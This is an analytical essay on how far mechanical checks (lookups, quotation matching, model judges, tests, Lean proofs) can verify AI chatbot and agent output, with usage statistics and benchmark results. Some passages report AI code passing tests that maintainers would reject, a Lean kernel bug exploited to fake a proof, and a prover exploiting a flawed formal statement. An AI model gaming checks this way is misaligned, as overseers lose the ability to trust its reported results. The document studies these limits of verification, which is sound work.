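Execution checks suit Technical Help best. This category made up 7.6% of messages in the full sample of *How People Use ChatGPT*, with 4.2% about programming, 3% about calculation and 0.4% about data analysis. Lookup checks suit Seeking Information, where many answers should be the same for every user.

Quotation checks suit tasks in which the user supplies a text. In about two-thirds of Writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise rework such a text. Writing made up 24% of messages, so for roughly 16% of all messages a program could compare at least the names, numbers and quoted words in the reply with the original.

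Proof checks apply only when a reply includes a formal proof. Such replies have no category of their own, but few of the 3% of messages about calculation are likely to call for a formal proof. Progress in formal mathematics therefore does little to increase the share of everyday chat that can be checked.

These matches are loose because companies designed the categories to describe what users want. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues class a runner's question about Boston Marathon qualifying times as Seeking Information, and a request for a workout plan suited to the runner's fitness as Practical Guidance. The qualifying times can all be looked up, but no record could settle whether the plan is right for that runner. The categories would be a good guide to the checks if every message were as clear as these two.

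Most categories are much more mixed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that Seeking Information ranges from celebrity trivia to interpreting symptoms. A program can check a celebrity's age by looking up their date of birth and doing a subtraction. A medical database may confirm that a symptom can accompany a disease, but no fixed procedure can tell from a chat message whether the user has that disease. The category also includes recipes, which are mostly instructions.

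Writing tasks vary even more in the number of claims in the output. A more polite rewrite of an email may contain no claims about the world, while a summary of a long report may contain dozens. A program can confirm that a figure in the summary also appears in the report, but not that the summary kept the main point or that a translation kept the tone.

How much a task leaves to the model's judgement, which Anthropic rated from 1 to 5, is another possible guide to whether the output can be checked mechanically, but often an unreliable one. Calculations, translations and short questions with answers scored lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest. A translation leaves the model little freedom, but judging it takes someone who knows both languages. Tests can show whether an app's buttons work, even though the model has a lot of freedom in making the app.

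Two logs with identical task shares may contain quite different conversations. Suh and Chang trained a program to guess which of two chat logs a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. They then selected conversations so that both logs had the same mix of functions, topics, follow-ups and lengths. The program still guessed correctly 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the matching had lowered its accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points. The experiment didn't examine claims, but it suggests that the checkable share measured for a category in one log may not hold for the same category in another.

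### An illustrative calculation

The following calculation uses the July 2025 shares from *How People Use ChatGPT*. It is an illustration and not a measurement, because the low and high figures for each category are assumptions. They estimate the share of claims in a typical reply that a mechanical check could settle if the checker had the user's text and ordinary reference records. A reply without claims counts as 0%. The formula is

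result = sum over categories of (share of messages × checkable share in that category)

For Practical Guidance, the low figure is 5%, because advice that fits one user rarely appears in any record. The high figure is about 40%, largely because of tutoring, which made up 36% of the category. It assumes that 80% of the claims in tutoring replies were textbook facts or calculations, and that 20% of the claims in the other replies were checkable.

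For Writing, the low figure is also 5%, which assumes that most replies polish personal messages or tell stories. The high figure is 60%, which assumes that 80% of the claims in reworked texts could be matched with the user's original, along with 20% of the claims in newly written ones. Reworked texts make up two-thirds of the category.

For Seeking Information, the high figure of 80% is based on the assumption that most questions resemble the one about marathon times. The low figure of 30% starts from Song and colleagues' test, in which human readers could settle only 58% of verifiable claims from search results. A program that needs an exact entry in a record would settle fewer, assumed here to be about half as many.

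The checkable share of Technical Help claims ranges from 40% to 90%. About half of the work messages in this category asked for information or advice, and half asked for a finished product such as code. The low figure assumes that only claims about the finished products can be checked, and only 80% of those. The range for Multimedia is 0% to 20%. The low figure is 0% because a generated picture usually makes no claims, and the high figure assumes many users ask the AI to read text or numbers from an image. For the other messages, the range is 0% to 10%.

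| Category | Share of messages | Low | High | Points added to the result | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 5% | 40% | 1.5 to 11.6 | 10.2 |
| Writing | 24% | 5% | 60% | 1.2 to 14.4 | 13.2 |
| Seeking Information | 24% | 30% | 80% | 7.2 to 19.2 | 12.0 |
| Multimedia | 7% | 0% | 20% | 0.0 to 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Technical Help | 5% | 40% | 90% | 2.0 to 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Other | 11% | 0% | 10% | 0.0 to 1.1 | 1.1 |
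| **Total** | **100%** | | | **11.9 to 52.2** | **40.4** |

Writing contributes more to the width of the range than any other category, at 13.2 of the 40.4 points. Seeking Information and Practical Guidance follow closely, and the three together account for 88% of the width. Technical Help has the best-developed checks but little effect, because so few messages belong to it. Even if tests could settle every claim in those replies, the upper total would rise by only half a point.

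Writing is the largest source of uncertainty only if the user's own text counts as a record. If a user asks for a shorter version of a cover letter that says she managed 40 people, a program can confirm that the new version has the same number, but not that the number is true. The user probably just wants nothing changed by accident, while an employer would care about her actual experience. If the user's text doesn't count, and the high figure for all Writing falls to 20%, the upper total drops from 52% to 43% and Seeking Information becomes the largest source of uncertainty.

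The calculation also weights every message equally, so a one-line answer counts as much as a ten-page report that may contain a hundred times as many claims. Counting claims instead would give more weight to the categories with the longest replies, but the usage statistics don't show which categories those are.

### Consumer chat, office work and coding agents

The same assumptions give different results for other mixes of tasks:

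| Mix | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| All consumer ChatGPT messages, July 2025 | 12% | 52% |
| Work messages only, July 2025 | 12% | 56% |
| Invented coding agent: 80% Technical Help, 20% Writing | 33% | 84% |

The work messages come from the same consumer plans. Writing made up about 40% of them, Practical Guidance 24% and Technical Help just over 10%. The calculation rounds Technical Help to 10% and divides the remaining 26% among the other categories in the same proportions as for all messages. The result barely changes because Writing, which also has a wide range, takes over much of the other categories' share and now accounts for half the width of the total range.

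Company accounts probably have a similar mix. In the messages that Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues classified, documentation and technical writing, technical digital work, and message drafting each made up a large share. The mix was broadly similar across industries and seniority levels, although finance staff did more financial tasks. Anthropic found that documents and reports were the main output of 20% of work conversations but only 6% of personal ones, where recommendations were much more common.

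The records available for checking may matter more than the mix of tasks. A company that connects an assistant to its sales database can check a revenue figure that would be uncheckable in a private chat. With such records, the true share of checkable statements in each category could be closer to the high estimate.

Coding agents differ much more from ordinary chat. In the invented mix, the low result is 33%, nearly three times the low result for consumer messages. Technical Help also replaces Writing as the main source of uncertainty, accounting for 40 of the 51 points between the low and high results. Most of that uncertainty is about how many of an agent's claims about its code have a test that can settle them. Real agents also do other work, and Anthropic found people using Claude Code for blog posts.

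The mix of tasks also differs by chatbot. In the publicly shared conversations that Yan and colleagues collected, Seeking Information made up 34.2% of user messages on ChatGPT and 63.3% on Perplexity, which presents itself as a search service. Technical Help was most common on Claude, at 17.0%. With the assumed range of 30% to 80%, Seeking Information alone would add 19 to 51 points on Perplexity. The upper end is about as much as all the ChatGPT categories together. People choose which conversations to share, and the model that sorted the messages agreed with human labels 82% of the time, so the differences between services are more reliable than the exact figures.

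### Whether use moved towards checkable tasks

The ChatGPT mix changed considerably in the year to July 2025, but the changes largely cancel out in this calculation. Writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, and Technical Help from 12% to about 5%. Seeking Information rose from 14% to 24%, and Multimedia from 2% to just over 7%. With the same assumptions, the range was 12% to 56% for the July 2024 mix and 12% to 52% a year later. Growth in Seeking Information more than offset the fall in Technical Help at both ends of the range. The high end fell mainly because Writing shrank by a third, which alone lowered it by 7.2 points.

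The number of Technical Help messages seems to have grown even though their share fell. Daily messages on the consumer plans rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025. Applying the July shares to those totals gives about 54 million Technical Help messages a day in 2024 and 131 million in 2025. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the share fell because programmers moved to coding agents and other software that uses the models directly. If so, people still use AI for some of the most checkable work, but the chat statistics no longer count it.

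OpenAI's later consumer figures have the same gap. *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex, and states that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Each series uses a sample of 100,000 messages a month, according to OpenAI's *Data Dictionary*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Multimedia was the fastest-growing use and had reached 7.8% of messages. That is only slightly above its level in July 2025, and guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the most common uses.

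The same publication describes a move from asking questions to "doing", meaning requests for a finished output. Such requests were more than twice as common at work as outside it. But a finished output isn't necessarily easier to check. In July 2025, about 56% of work messages asked for one, but nearly 35% of all work messages were requests for writing. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar emphasis on writing in more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026, after leaving out schoolwork. Content writing accounted for 14.5% and professional and business writing for 10.2%, compared with 0.08% for software quality testing.

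People also used Claude's chat for a wider range of tasks. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations in February 2026, according to Anthropic data summarised in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Personal use had risen to 42%, and coursework had fallen to 12%. The fall in coursework probably lowers the checkable share a little, since coursework tends to have textbook answers. The 35% isn't comparable with the one-sixth of conversations that produced code or technical work in Anthropic's later data, because a conversation about programming may produce only an explanation.

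The clearest shift away from factual questions is in the chat histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first and last three active months of 449 users, a median of 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which users mainly expressed feelings, made statements or reflected rose by 13.7 percentage points, while the share mainly seeking information or advice fell by 10.6 points. But when one of the researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations, nearly all also contained a request. In one, a user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. One could check much of the answer against a drug database, even though the conversation counts as self-expression.

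## How often do lookup and quotation settle a claim?

Looking up a claim doesn't always settle it. In one test, people given search results reached a verdict on only 58% of verifiable claims. Citations make the search easier, and programs can reliably check whether a cited source exists and contains the quoted words. But a person or a model judge usually has to decide whether those words support the claim. In a 2026 test, several models quoted their sources almost perfectly, but the quotations fully supported only about a third of their claims.

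### What a web search could settle

The 58% comes from the 2024 VeriScore study by Song and colleagues, in which three annotators compared 320 claims with Google results. For each claim, the annotators saw up to ten results, each consisting of a title, a link and a short excerpt.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive: no result settled some part of the claim | 128 | 40% |
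| Inconclusive: results conflicted | 7 | 2.2% |

Disagreement between the annotators explains little of this. The three judged the same 50 claims and all agreed on 41, including 15 they found inconclusive.

The search results contradicted only nine (6%) of the 144 claims they did not support, so a failure to find support is weak evidence that a claim is false. VeriScore's automatic version combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category, so a low score may mean that the answer was wrong or that the evidence was hard to find.

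Some inconclusive claims were too vague to look up, and others connected facts that no search result mentioned together. Song and colleagues reviewed 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers and found that some were inconclusive because they summed up so much that checking them would take many documents. One was that Marshall's leadership and strategic acumen ensured that a field manoeuvre in the Philippines went flawlessly. Military records might confirm that the manoeuvre took place and who led it, but someone would have to read several accounts to judge whether it went flawlessly and whether Marshall was the reason.

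The supported claims were more like statements in an encyclopaedia, but even they often needed a person to judge them. One was that Indigenous women in Australia were not fully enfranchised until "much later". A search result gave the year as 1962, six decades later than for other women. A person can see that this supports the claim, but a program that compares dates has no rule for "much later".

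A more thorough search would probably have settled more of the 320 claims. The annotators worked from only excerpts of pages. The first search result helped support or contradict the claim 36% of the time, and the sixth to ninth results still did so 27% to 29% of the time.

### Does the cited source exist?

A citation can name a real source and still misquote it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, describes a court filing that cited a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct volume and page, but attributed to the opinion a passage it doesn't contain, which called a lawyer's duty to supervise "nondelegable". Looking up the case in a database would not have revealed the error. Verma presents this kind of error as harder to detect than an invented case, but a text search of the full opinion would expose it, if the checker had access to that text.

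Invented sources remain common in AI answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested web links that ten models gave for one set of questions and three models gave for another. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't work. The models had made up 3% to 13% of all links, while other broken links had gone stale. Deep research agents, which search many sources and write long reports, had the highest rates of invented links. Models that gave more citations per question didn't make fewer errors per citation.

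Broken links are relatively easy to fix, because an agent can test its links before it replies. When agents used a link-checking tool called urlhealth to correct their own answers, the number of broken links fell by a factor between 6 and 79, to under 1% of the total. The improvement depended on how well each agent used the tool.

### Does it contain the quoted words?

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) introduced GopherCite, a model that answers questions and quotes its evidence. GopherCite uses a special syntax for quotations, and while it is quoting, the system restricts its output to exact text from the documents it has retrieved. This prevents false quotations, so nobody has to check the wording afterwards. The researchers still asked people to rate whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, because the restriction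 guarantees neither.

Most recent models can quote accurately without such a restriction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and the relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They told the models to follow every clinical claim with a word-for-word quotation and the name of its section. The evaluation then had several steps:

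1. A program split each answer into sentences, and a language model picked out those that made a clinical claim.
2. A program checked whether each of these sentences had a citation directly attached to it.
3. A program searched the named section for the quoted words. It ignored minor differences in formatting and allowed an ellipsis in the middle.
4. A model judge decided whether the quotations supported all, some or none of the sentence.

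The table shows the share of claim sentences that passed each step for five of the models. The last column also counts sentences for which the researchers found a better quotation in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Has a citation | Has an accurate quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
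| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Eleven of the 14 models attached an accurate quotation to more than 90% of their claims, and the other three were all small models. GPT-4.1 mini left about half of its claims without a citation, and 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's citations contained a quotation that failed the text search.

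*GRACE* (2026) tested two small models on questions about Canadian law, both with and without the text of the statute. A program compared their quotations with the statute and counted those it couldn't trace. Without the text, both models produced substantially more untraceable quotations and had trouble finding the right parts of the law. One of them, trained for this task, cited 78% of the sections used in the reference answers when it had the statute and 17% when it didn't.

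### Does the passage support the claim?

If a claim is only about what a document says, finding the words in the document settles it. But most quotations are evidence for some other claim, and quoting accurately isn't enough to settle that claim. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a quotation check would have passed 98% of Claude Opus 5's claims, although the quotations fully supported only 37%.

Most of the others had partial support. In an invented example, a sentence recommends a drug and a date for a follow-up test, but the quotation mentions only the drug. A hurried doctor might see a genuine quotation and assume it covers both. Long sentences are more likely to have this problem, though Zhang and colleagues found that length doesn't fully explain it.

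The search for better quotations raised Claude Opus 5's result from 37% to 85%, so much of the missing support was in the guidelines and the model had quoted too little of it. Asking for longer quotations, or for one quotation per detail, might help, but readers would have more text to check, and someone would still have to decide whether it was enough to support the claim.

Here a model judge made that decision. Zhang and colleagues validated the judge against human judgments, but model judges can be much less reliable when an error is subtle. Verma tested this with real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, replacing some with citations to unrelated cases and changing only the page number in others. A model judge received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited source, or only the cited page if the citation gave one, and had to decide whether the source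 supported the claim.

Verma tested 14 model configurations, ranging from GPT-4o to 2026 models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. When they missed a wrong page, it was usually because the page discussed the same topic as the claim.

The judges that caught the most errors didn't necessarily make the best checkers, as these results for court opinions show:

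| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% |

Suppose a set of 1,000 citations includes 100 with the wrong page. At these rates, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 37 of them, miss the other 63, and wrongly flag about 37 of the 900 valid citations, so half of its warnings would be false. GPT-5.4 would catch about 60 bad citations but wrongly flag about 118 valid ones. Telling the models to check whether the cited page supports the claim improved detection by 10 to 28 percentage points in court opinions but also produced more false alarms.

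The test may slightly understate the judges' accuracy, because a neighbouring page can sometimes support the same claim. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Even so, labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large between unrelated cases and wrong pages. If the lawyer had quoted the opinion, a text search could have found the right page without a model judge.

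### Tracing claims back to a source

Many claims in research reports rely on a citation elsewhere in the text. Han and colleagues' DEER benchmark therefore sorts claims into six types, illustrated here mostly with their solar panel examples.

| Type | Where the evidence is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | In a citation in the same sentence | Multi-junction solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories (with a citation). |
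| B | In a citation elsewhere in the same paragraph or section | The increase comes from layering different semiconductors. |
| C | In a citation in an earlier paragraph or section | Higher efficiency will reduce the land needed for solar farms. |
| D | None needed, because the claim describes or sums up the report | The report has reviewed recent advances in solar technology. |
| E | None needed, because the claim is common knowledge or the writer's own result | Photosynthesis converts light into chemical energy. |
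| F | Needed but missing | The panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. |

DEER counts types A to C as verifiable. For types B and C, a language model identifies the earlier sentence that the claim depends on, and the claim inherits that sentence's citation. In the example, the claims about semiconductors and land both inherit the citation for the 45% figure. A model judge then compares each claim with the source. The source may not cover an inherited claim. A paper on laboratory efficiency could easily leave out land, and the judge should then mark the land claim "not supported".

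Tracing increased the share of verifiable claims that the system could compare with a source from 62.5% to about 91%, but the tracing was only moderately accurate. In a test on 131 claims of types B and C, about 71% of the citations it assigned were correct, and it found about 74% of those it should have. A rule that collected every citation within a wide window around the claim found 93%, but only 56% of those it collected were relevant. That rule needs no judgement, but it creates more work for whoever reads the sources.

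Assigning the types is also difficult. The four models Han and colleagues tested had F1 scores of only 59 to 69 out of 100. GPT-5.2, the most expensive of the four, did no better than GPT-5-mini, the cheapest. Those two models scored about 80 on the simpler task of separating verifiable claims from the rest. Because of these errors, some claims are never checked against a source.

To test the source check, two people compared 100 claims of types A to C with their sources. They found 82 supported and 5 not supported, which leaves 13 for the third label, used for problems such as missing pages and paywalls. The two agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.80).

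DEER's model judge agreed with the human verdict on only 77% of the 87 claims that people could settle. Marking every claim "supported" would have been right 94% of the time. Only five of the claims lacked support, so at least 15 of the judge's 20 errors were rejections of supported claims. The judge was instructed to be extremely strict and, to save money, was given only the two most relevant passages from each source. With four passages, its accuracy rose to 79%. It reached 88% on a set that included claims the researchers had made false by negating them or changing their numbers.

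### Citations in deep research reports

DEER tries to find sources for uncited claims. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and counts any uncited claim as unsupported. It used three sets of research questions to test four deep research agents that cite sources. In the first drafts, the cited pages supported 63% to 83% of the claims that had citations, but only 29% to 65% of all claims.

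The share of claims that sources support can depend heavily on whether uncited claims are counted. On one set of questions, the sources OpenAI's agent cited supported 64% of its cited claims but 29% of all its claims, which implies that only about 45% of its claims had a citation. Tracing might have found sources for some of the uncited claims.

When Chen and colleagues asked the agents to revise their reports, citation quality usually fell. The largest drops came when they asked Perplexity's agent only to reflect on its report and revise it. The share of its cited claims that had support fell from 72% to 16% on the same set of questions. Anyone relying on a citation check would need to run it again after each revision.

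Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, looked more closely at why citations fail. They had four commercial agents write investment reports on 25 large US companies, following outlines based on the reports of two research firms. Language models extracted an average of 19 to 30 claims from each report and compared them with the cited pages. A claim counted as uncheckable if its link was generic, was inaccessible or led to a page whose content keeps changing.

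| Agent | Outline | Supported | Not supported by the source | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Firm A | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| | Firm B | 83.0% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | Firm A | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| | Firm B | 81.0% | 17.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini | Firm A | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| | Firm B | 45.0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Grok | Firm A | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |
| | Firm B | 40.6% | 45.7% | 13.7% |

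With Firm A's outline, the sources supported 53% to 86% of the claims, and 3% to 13% were uncheckable. With Firm B's outline, Gemini's uncheckable share more than tripled, to 43%, though the companies and quarters were the same. The agents ran on 2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current agents may cite sources more reliably.

Numerical claims had less support than descriptive ones in seven of the eight agent-and-outline combinations. A possible reason is that a wrong number is easier to notice, and a judge may be more generous with a loosely worded description.

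Haque and colleagues give three examples of failed citations:

- One report dated the end of a UK investigation into Amazon to February 2024, but the cited government page gave the date as 3 November.
- Another correctly valued the software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion, but the link didn't work, and a web archive had no record that the page had ever existed.
- A third gave the number of Amazon shares as about 10.6 billion. Other evidence supported the figure, but the cited page didn't mention it.

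A program could catch the wrong date by comparing it with the page, provided it found the right entry in the timetable. In the other two examples, the claim was correct and only the citation was bad, so rejecting every claim that fails a citation check would remove some true statements.

Human analysts' reports often lack citations, so Haque and colleagues had GPT-5.2 search the web for evidence. It confirmed 76% of the claims in Firm A's reports, failed to verify 19% and marked 5% as errors. These figures aren't directly comparable with the agents' results, because GPT-5.2 could use any source it found.

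Some of the apparent errors came from rounding or conflicting evidence. One analyst wrote that Johnson & Johnson had bought Momenta Pharmaceuticals for $6 billion. A press release implied an equity value of $6.5 billion, and the difference exceeded the check's 1% tolerance. A program can apply that tolerance, but it can't determine whether the analyst made a mistake or measured the price differently.

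## How far do execution and proof reach in code and mathematics?

Code and mathematics make up a small part of everyday chat, but they have the strongest mechanical checks. A test can show that a program behaves correctly on the inputs someone tried, and a formal proof can cover every input. Neither can show whether the code is good enough to use, or whether a formal statement matches what people meant. In a 2026 study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human work.

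### What a passing test establishes

Suppose a user asks for a function that averages two whole numbers, and an assistant writes one that adds them and halves the sum. A test runs the function on 4 and 6 and compares the result with 5. If the test passes, the function gives the right answer for those two numbers.

A function that averages two numbers by adding them and halving the sum may pass some tests and still fail on other inputs. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. In some languages a larger sum wraps round to a negative number, so the function would give the average of 2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 as −147,483,648. A computer running a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to try all 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, but an experienced tester would think of trying very large numbers.

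Some faults don't affect the result. A function would pass the same test even if it also copied the user's password into a public file, or if the next programmer couldn't understand it. The test also can't show that the user really needed a weighted average.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared test results with human review twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The person who originally did each task had also written tests for it, which the agent couldn't see. The agent's code passed all the tests for its task in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of ±19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes.

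Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or data types, and one got the core function wrong. Apart from faults in the core function, the problems were about as common in the code that passed as in the code that failed. METR estimated that the four would take a person 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original tasks took. Four submissions is a very small sample, and METR's staff made these judgements without the projects' maintainers. Some of these problems can also be checked mechanically, since a program can enforce formatting rules or list the lines of code that no test runs.

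One of the tasks was to write a JavaScript function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji. The human author wrote 26 test cases for it. The agent's version includes a line for texts with a character count of zero, but its count is always at least one, so the line never takes effect. A test that compares results can't detect this unused line, which could confuse whoever edits the code next.

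SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and it counts a solution as correct if it passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four working maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 of the problems and came from five models released in 2024 and 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient towards the AI.

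To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

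METR's published counts imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, just over half the rate for human-written changes. The human rate is based on only 47 changes, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Even at 55%, the human rate would be higher than the AI rate.

Some of the rejections were for poor style, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the problem, so the tests had missed functional faults too. The tests were more reliable when a change failed them. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 of the problems and found a valid solution among them for only one problem.

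The models had a single attempt, with no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may already avoid them. But even if every change that passed the tests were also good enough to merge, people would have to review the code to find that out, because running the tests only shows whether the change passes them.

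### How a proof covers every input

In Lean, a statement determines what a proof of it must contain. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof about all whole numbers is a procedure that takes any whole number and produces a proof for that number, so a finite text can cover infinitely many cases.

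People and AI systems usually write short commands, which other programs expand into a complete proof of very small steps. Lean's kernel then checks that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. The commands and the model that wrote them don't have to be trustworthy, because the kernel should reject any faulty proof. If someone tried to prove that the averaging function is correct for every pair of 32-bit numbers, the attempt would fail and expose the fault with large numbers.

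The kernel is small, but it has had bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two within a week, either of which could have let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding one of them, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A proof exploiting that bug couldn't pass comparator, the stricter tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs.

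The other bug could, and Ramana Kumar had used it, with AI assistance, to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after the bug was reported, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Several independently written kernels can check the same proof, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. This protects well against accidents but less well against deliberate deception, because an attacker can look for a different bug in each kernel. One alternative kernel, nanoda, didn't have the bug that Kumar found, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

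### Proofs too long to read

By autumn 2026, AI agents could translate some of the longest proofs in mathematics into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents took 11 days to produce the September proof, which includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. People gave only occasional instructions about what to do next. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that by November a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database. This took 30 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

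Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers the largest of these projects, the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are the mathematical objects that describe symmetry, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which formalized it in 24 days. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that Axiom has since formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry.

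| Work | Lines of Lean | Earlier proof by people |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | Yes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | Yes |
| Stacks Project | About 16 million | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | About 17 million | No |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | About 1 million | No |

Even where people already had a proof, the formal version could improve on it. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record of the classification of finite simple groups, along with many smaller errors such as misprints. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* after finding a problem in a published argument.

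Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, and there was no older proof to compare it with. The day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean reported that its checker had accepted the code. By contrast, reviewers of Andrew Wiles's first attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, in 1993, worked for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap.

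### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Someone still has to judge whether the statement Lean checked is the one people care about. Comparator makes this job much smaller. A person writes a file containing the theorem's statement without a proof, and the tool checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, using the same definitions. The person has to understand the statement and its definitions, but not the millions of lines that prove it.

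The statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and Mathlib already contained a version of it. The Yang–Mills problem was much harder to state formally. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and part of the problem is to show that the theory has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI announced a proof of that part on October 26. No program could judge whether the Lean code corresponded to the problem, so five outside physicists had to, and on November 10 they said they were satisfied that it did. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page written proof. They didn't need to, because there was also a formal proof.

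A mistake in the formal statement can make a hard problem trivial. The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved the formal version of problem 480 on Paul Erdős's well-known list by exploiting an error in the formal statement. Such a proof can be valid without solving the original problem.

A written proof can also differ from the formal one published with it. In September OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. It published a paper along with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, argues that the code does not translate the paper faithfully, for example in an estimate in Lemma 8.6. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee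 that the written argument is correct.

Hansen nevertheless thinks the code accurately represents a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. To show that the solutions can break down, only the code's final theorem and definitions have to match the problem, but to show that the paper's argument is correct, every step that matters in the paper has to match the code as well. People have found mismatches like these one at a time, so these cases don't show how often AI translations go wrong.

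### Programs that come with a proof

Programmers can use Lean to prove things about software too. In one project, ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression software zlib. One of its main theorems covers all data of less than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

In other words, nobody loses anything by compressing a file and then restoring it. But the following program also satisfies that equation:

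```
def compress(data):
    return data

def decompress(data):
    return data
```

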